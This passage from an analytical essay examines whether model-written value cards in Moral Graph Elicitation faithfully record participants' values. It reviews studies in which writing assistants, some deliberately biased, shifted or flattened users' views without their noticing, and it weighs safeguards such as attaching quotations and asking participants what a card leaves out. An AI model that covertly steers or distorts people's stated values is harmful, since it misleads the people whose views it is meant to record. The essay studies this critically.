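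Most participants said they didn't want a model to make their views seem more extreme, yet they endorsed paragraphs that on average did so. These may be consistent, because someone could easily miss a change of 4.5 points in a single paragraph, or accept it in return for clearer writing.

To test whether people were unaware of these effects, Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new participants. Some had to click through a warning before they edited the paragraph and again before they chose a version. Some of the warnings mentioned unwelcome effects, such as a tendency to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain the preference. But a general warning doesn't tell people which words in their own paragraph to look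 at, so they could believe it and still miss the problem.

In a further experiment, the researchers used a scoring model trained on readers' ratings to steer the output toward text that distorted people's views less. This reduced the distortion, but people accepted the text less often. If the same is true of value cards, an organiser who adjusted the card-writing prompt to maximize approval could end up with less accurate cards.

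### Whether people notice a model's influence

A participant who sees only her own card and perhaps a few others can't notice homogenization. At most, she can notice that her card lacks something or that an idea in it came from the model.

Studies of writing assistants suggest that people often miss the second of these. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had people write about whether social media is good for society, with suggestions from a model that favoured one side. Most of the 1,000 people who used the model were unaware that it had affected their writing. Among those who already shared its opinion, 34% thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed with it.

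The people whose views differed most from the model's were the least likely to report its influence. Some of the 20-to-34 gap may reflect a real difference in influence, because people who agreed with the model also accepted more of its suggestions. The gap is worrying for value elicitation if those who disagreed were influenced without noticing.

To study how this influence works, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, and replayed each session to help them remember what they were thinking. The suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then spent much of their effort deciding whether they agreed with a suggestion, and built on the ones they accepted. They didn't notice the influence, and felt fully in control because they could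 always change the text.

The researchers also analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that a topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the model had suggested something about it, even after accounting for text the writer had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the model based its suggestions on what people had already typed. The interviews are more relevant to value cards, because they suggest that being able to edit makes people feel in control even if they don't edit. The option to edit could therefore raise approval of the cards without making them more accurate.

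Both studies used older models that the researchers had instructed to take a side, whereas MGE's chatbot has no such instruction. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarizes two later experiments, also with deliberately biased models. In one, most people were again unaware of the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. In the other, by Teng and colleagues, five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so their opinion of a chatbot gave little indication of whether it had changed their minds.

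### Voice and ownership

People notice more when researchers ask about something specific. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who had a model generate much of their text rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote unaided did. The difference in voice was about 1.4 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the reported test. Yet the heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the unaided writers were. With only 27 heavy users, the study could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction, but probably not one as large as the difference in voice.

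A satisfaction survey would have missed what these people knew about their own essays. The MGE survey could miss something similar, since a participant might feel that a card represents her well and also that she would never put it that way. For some people this would be a minor matter of style, but for a participant who would have used a religious or kinship term that the card left out, the wording may be part of the value.

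The heavy users also knew that a model had written much of their text, so their ratings of its voice may reflect that knowledge rather than anything they detected in the prose. A fairer test would ask people to recognise their own statement among several rewrites.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not it legally is. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) and *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) review research in which people tend to feel less ownership of a text when they have written less of it themselves. On this evidence, participants should feel little ownership of a value card, because the model writes all of it.

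But ownership can also depend on how much people put into the prompt. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories that a model produced from them. An MGE interview is in effect a long, personal prompt, so participants might feel that the resulting card is their own even if it contains little of what they said. No study seems to have tested this with value cards.

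People can also endorse a text without feeling that they wrote it. The same paper describes a postcard experiment in which people felt little ownership of messages that a model had written entirely, but still didn't name the model as the author. A participant could likewise put her name to her card without feeling much attachment to the words. Her approval would then be sincere, but it wouldn't mean that she had compared the card closely with what she had said.

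### Approval straight after an interview

A participant who checks her card carefully may still be comparing it with priorities that the conversation has just changed. In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported an experiment on this with 200 US adults. Each participant gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in a city where their partner didn't want to live. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire about their own values.

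The groups differed only at the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to about ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or promote any value. A control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The questionnaire had 19 items for each dilemma, which participants rated from 1 to 6. The researchers grouped most of the items under four headings from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE, which includes achievement and power), conservation (CO, which includes tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (ST, or concern for others). They then calculated

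personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

where the multipliers are the numbers of items. A positive score means that a person ranks personal values above social ones.

All the groups began with negative average scores for personal focus. After the conversations, personal focus rose more than in the control group, by 0.43 points in the ChatGPT group, 0.38 in the Claude group and 0.31 in the Gemini group (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would raise the share of people who rank personal values first from about a third to about half.

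By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference between the conversation groups and the control group had almost disappeared. Most of the narrowing came from a fall in the conversation groups' scores, but about a third came from a continued rise in the control group's. The fall still suggests the conversations changed people's priorities only briefly.

In MGE, the model writes the card at the end of the interview, and participants judge it then or soon afterwards. Suppose the mother puts respect for her husband's elder brother slightly ahead of her son's success at school, and the conversation briefly reverses that order. She might accept a card about helping the boy succeed, then realise the next day that it misstated her priorities. Her approval wouldn't reveal the error, because the card and her judgement of it would reflect the same temporary shift. Rahman and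 colleagues similarly warn that value profiles collected right after an exchange with a model may partly reflect what the exchange made prominent.

The shift could also have affected the votes on which values are wiser, because participants read the stories after their interviews. But the shift came mainly from self-enhancement, and the experiment found no clear rise in openness to change, the group of values that includes independent thought. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that talking to a chatbot made people prefer personal conscience to religious obedience.

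There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to MGE. The participants discussed other people's dilemmas rather than answering questions about their own lives. The conversation groups also spent about four minutes longer on the task than the control group, so extra time to think might explain part of the effect. MGE interviewees are asked what they cherish for its own sake, which might shift their priorities in a different direction or not at all. An average shift of less than half a point on a six-point scale is also unlikely to overturn a deeply held commitment, though it could change the order of two values a person ranks almost equally.

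Participants' advice and value rankings showed no sign of becoming more alike in the experiment. By the third dilemma, the value profiles in the conversation groups did differ less from one another, relative to the control group, but only in how strongly people ranked some values above others. The rankings themselves stayed about as varied as before. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small change, but it is some evidence that conversation alone doesn't lead people to the same priorities, at least when they write the final text themselves.

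Participants liked all three models, and their ratings didn't predict whose priorities had shifted. The seven measures of how they saw the model together accounted for 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could easily be chance. Klingefjord and colleagues report no follow-up survey, so it is unknown how many participants would have approved of the same cards a week later.

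## Ways to keep participants' own content in the record

Organisers who want to keep a participant's content in a card need safeguards other than approval, because high approval doesn't show that the content was kept. Researchers have tested several safeguards, but mostly on essays, stories and survey questions, so the results apply to value statements only by analogy.

### A duty to an elder on two cards

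Suppose the mother in the homework example speaks Hindi at home, where the boy calls his father's elder brother "Tauji". She types in English, "We would ask his Tauji. He is the eldest, so he decides, and we don't go against him."

A model might turn this into a generic card titled "Family Support":

- OPPORTUNITIES to involve trusted relatives
- GUIDANCE from people with more life experience
- MOMENTS when the boy feels heard

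It could also write a card titled "Tauji Decides":

- DECISIONS about a child that belong to Tauji, his father's elder brother
- THE DUTY of the boy's parents to accept what Tauji decides
- HIS PLACE as the eldest, which gives him the right to decide

A checker who had listed the contents of her answer before seeing the cards would mark them like this:

| In her answer | "Family Support" | "Tauji Decides" |
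| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents turn to someone in the family | Kept | Kept |
| That person is the father's elder brother | Lost | Kept |
| The term "Tauji" | Lost | Kept, with an explanation |
| He makes the decision | Lost | Kept |
| The parents don't go against him | Lost | Kept |
| His right comes from being the eldest | Changed to experience | Kept |

The checker would also mark the line about the boy feeling heard as added. Both cards have three lines, so the specific one takes up no more space. The specific card could still be wrong, because "we don't go against him" might describe a habit rather than a duty. The chatbot would need to ask her which she meant.

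### Instructions to edit lightly

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to preserve the participant's voice. Van Nuenen (2026) tested this in *Voice Under Revision* by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. One prompt asked only for a rewrite, another asked for an improved story with the same meaning, and a third asked for an improved story that preserved "the author's voice and emotional tone".

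With the first prompt, all three models shifted 13 features of style in the same direction. For example, they used longer words and fewer contractions and first-person pronouns. The instruction about voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't alter their direction. It was better at stopping the models from adding things, such as dramatic phrasing, than from removing things, which is the greater worry for value statements. In the example, a model given such an instruction might not add the line about the boy feeling heard but still drop "we don't go against him".

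Van Nuenen also found that rewriting reduced causal words and increased abstract language. The "so" in the mother's "so he decides" is a causal word that links the uncle's authority to its source.

All three prompts asked for an improvement or a rewrite. A stricter instruction might do better, although Abdulhai and colleagues found shifts in meaning even when they told models to correct only the grammar. An organiser could instead tell the model to copy kinship terms, religious terms and statements of who must obey whom, then use software to check that the terms appear on the card. This is only a proposal, and it would also preserve some slogans and require someone to decide in advance which kinds of words to protect.

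### Showing people the assistant's values

Gao and colleagues tested whether people rely less on a writing assistant after learning that it may have values of its own. They asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey at least ten times each and presented its typical answers as bar charts. The Indian and American participants then each wrote two short texts with its suggestions.

One group saw no charts, and a second saw charts before writing. The other two groups first answered the same questions about themselves. One of these then saw the model's charts, and the other saw charts comparing the model's answers with their own.

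| Group | People | Model's share of text, Indians | Model's share of text, Americans | Texts with personal details | Average similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No charts | 40 | 51% | 22% | 39% | 0.53 |
| Charts only | 39 | 36% | 11% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Own answers, then charts | 34 | 41% | 20% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Own answers, then comparison | 36 | 48% | 18% | 29% | 0.60 |

(The paper prints 38% for Indians in the comparison group, but it also reports a fall of 5.6% from the group without charts, which gives 48%. Only 48% fits the paper's overall averages.)

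The model's share of the text was 20% lower on average in the three groups that saw charts. Only the charts-only group differed significantly from the group without charts (23.8% versus 36.4% across both countries). This result is borderline, and the test counted 158 texts as independent although 79 people wrote two each. If the model's shares of a person's two texts were correlated above about 0.4, the result would not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. A correlation that high seems quite possible, since someone who relies on suggestions once will probably do so again.

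The similarity scores are more troubling. Texts in the charts-only group were less alike than those written without charts, but texts in the other two groups were more alike. The researchers tested only whether similarity fell. Counting people instead of pairs of texts, as with the earlier Indian and American essays, gives a t of about 2.1 for the fall in the charts-only group and about 2.0 for the rise in the comparison group. The evidence that charts reduce homogenization is therefore barely stronger than the evidence that a comparison increases it. Chance differences in the topics each group wrote about could also have affected the scores, because leave requests tend to resemble one another.

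The order matters for Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) because participants discuss their own values before they see a card, which is closer to the two groups in which the charts did little good. If the charts helped, they did so by getting people to write more themselves, whereas MGE participants receive a finished card. When Röttger and colleagues warned people about finished paragraphs, the warnings had no reliable effect on editing.

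Sakai and colleagues propose having the software flag a draft that departs from the user's usual style. Unlike a general warning, a flag could at least direct attention to particular words, but the researchers haven't tested the proposal.

### Interviewing in the participant's language

An interview in Hindi would let the mother use "Tauji" without explaining it, and she might well say more. Sakai and colleagues compared Japanese and English prompts and found that the prompt's language also affects how a model writes, though the choice of model mattered about as much. Drafts by GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 politeness markers per 100 words and those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.3, a slightly larger gap than the one between the two languages.

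Changing the language of a prompt seems to have little effect on a model's default values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of human respondents in 13 combinations of country and language. The table shows how much closer each kind of prompt brought a model to local answers than a plain English prompt did. With the plain English prompt, the models were about 0.31 to 0.37 away from local answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the model moved further away.

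| Model | Local language only | "I am from [country]" | Answer as if from the country | Predict a local person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Local-language interviews are therefore worth offering because of what participants can say in them, but they won't by themselves correct what the model adds. They also cost more, because an organiser needs people who can check the cards in each language. If software then translates the cards into English to merge them, content may be lost at that stage instead.

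Locally developed models did no better in this test. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked models for predictions, Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from Arab respondents' answers, while all four general models moved closer. Jais's small size may explain the result. *From remembering to shaping* (2026), a design study, is more encouraging. When a model knew the local architecture, people recreating their heritage in virtual reality could concentrate on their memories instead of correcting the model's style.

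Training a model on local survey data can also shrink the differences between its answers for people from different countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as individuals of a given country, age, sex, class and so on. Every model came closer to real people's answers, but the measured difference between countries fell from between 17 and 32 points to below 11. Among real respondents, it is 37.9 points. The difference also fell when the researchers left Americans and Australians out of the training data, so Western respondents weren't the cause.

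When a model knows only a few facts about someone, the most common answer will often be right, so training for accuracy encourages the model to give it. A card-writing model trained this way might replace a generic Western value with a generic Indian one. The risk is smaller when the model has the participant's own answer, and a model trained for a single community might behave differently.

### Telling the model which culture to expect

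Cultural prompting, which means telling a model which culture to adapt to, takes far fewer resources than training. Luther and Brown (2025) tested it on eight models and six countries in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, using a questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions of culture. Seven models moved closer overall to the countries' real scores, but Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away. Prompts for France backfired, with all eight models ending up closer to the United States than to France.

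A model can also move toward a country's average by exaggerating stereotypes about that country. Wedgwood and colleagues found that prompts naming a country worked best on conspicuous topics such as religion and worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, predicted far more institutional trust in India than Indians reported. Wedgwood and colleagues also cite research by Durmus and colleagues in which such prompts led a model to give stereotyped reasons for its answers.

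Suppose another mother from the same town types only, "We would ask someone in the family." A model told that she is Indian might write "Tauji Decides" for her too, even though she meant her sister. That card would look culturally sensitive but be false, while "Family Support" would be roughly true.

One proposal is to let the model use a participant's background to understand her words but not to add content. For example, if she writes "Tauji", the model could use her knowledge of Hindi to interpret the word. If she writes "someone" instead, the model would have to ask her who she means.

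Sakai and colleagues raise a similar problem with assistants that adapt their style automatically. These assistants may stereotype people or seem to mimic them. Letting users choose the style avoids some of this but gives them more work. Sakai and colleagues leave open which approach is better.

### Keeping quotations beside the model's text

An organiser can attach the participant's exact words to each line of a card. In *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026), a model listed the main considerations from each group's discussion at a design workshop, describing each in at most five words and adding a quotation. A researcher first removed names from the transcripts, and the team checked every quotation against the transcripts. Two researchers each did the same task for one group, and their lists overlapped with the model's but differed in emphasis.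 Checking quotations can therefore catch invented words but not a poor choice of what to quote.

Keeping participants' exact words helps most when the meaning depends on a small word. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a study of how chatbots store past conversations, gives the example of a user who asked for a programming feature "everywhere". A summary recorded that the user liked the feature but dropped "everywhere", while a field for exact quotations kept it. Similarly, the quotation "so he decides" would show a reader that "Family Support" had missed something.

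However, a summary can still be wrong when a quotation appears beside it. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study of interviews about health care, a model and human researchers picked the same quotations, but the model often overgeneralized what they meant. The researchers used its summaries mainly to find passages and often went back to the transcripts. In *Disentangling Threads* (2026), people who tried a tool for analysing online forums also wanted to check summaries against the original comments and didn't want the summaries to replace them.

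Quotations take time to read and reduce participants' privacy somewhat. The Christian woman in the US trial talked about a pregnancy scare, and a friend might recognise the story even with her name removed. Quotations also make no difference to the result unless a later step uses them. The designers of MGE suggest training a model by rating its replies against the cards, so a quotation stored beside a card would not affect the training.

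### Asking what is missing

Editing gives participants a chance to restore what a model removed, but they may stop too early. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's usual style, as measured by embeddings. But the edited drafts were still closer to the model's style, and they resembled other people's edited drafts more than the writer's own unaided texts. Participants still rated their edited drafts and their unaided texts as equally representative of their style.

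The study suggests that people can answer yes to "Does this represent you?" even when much of the model's wording remains. It measured style, so it can't show that people overlook missing duties.

Another option, also only a proposal, is for an organiser to show the participant her original answer beside the card and ask, "What does this card leave out or change from your answer?" She would then compare two texts instead of judging whether the card alone seems acceptable.

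Asking this question would take a few more minutes and produce some trivial complaints. It would also miss anything the participant never said because everyone at home knows it, which is a reason to have someone from her community read the card too. The card also has to change in response to the answer. The Christian woman volunteered this kind of correction, but her card was not changed.

### Whether specific cards can produce a shared standard

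The main argument against keeping every detail is that the process may never produce a standard that applies to anyone else. A developer can't train a chatbot for the public to defer to one boy's Tauji. Strangers can't easily judge whether "Tauji Decides" is wiser than another family's card, and under MGE's strict merging criteria, "Tauji Decides" would match hardly any other card.

The US trial, which had 85 values and at most 15 votes per link, gives a rough idea of how more specific cards would reduce the votes on each link. If such cards had produced 400 values, with links in the same proportion, there would have been about 470 links with three votes each. A majority among three voters means very little. Restoring 15 votes per link would take about 2,350 participants, and the extra participants would add new cards of their own.

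This is a good argument against using the most specific cards as the standard, but not for discarding them. An organiser could keep "Tauji Decides" as the mother's record and place it under a more general card, with a policy such as "THE RELATIVE whom the family recognises as entitled to decide". Someone who would defer to a grandmother could share the general card. It drops the particular person but keeps the duty, as with the religious leader, whereas "Family Support" drops both.

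This two-level record is also a proposal, though Konya and colleagues did something similar by printing each group's full statement under a shared heading. The record would take more work to maintain, and developers might read only the general cards.

Some values can't be generalized in this way. The Christian woman would still reject a card about following whatever religious authority the user recognises, because it would help Muslims follow Islam. Part of her belief is that one authority is right for everyone. A developer can reasonably leave that claim out of a public chatbot's rules, but the record should still show that she made it.
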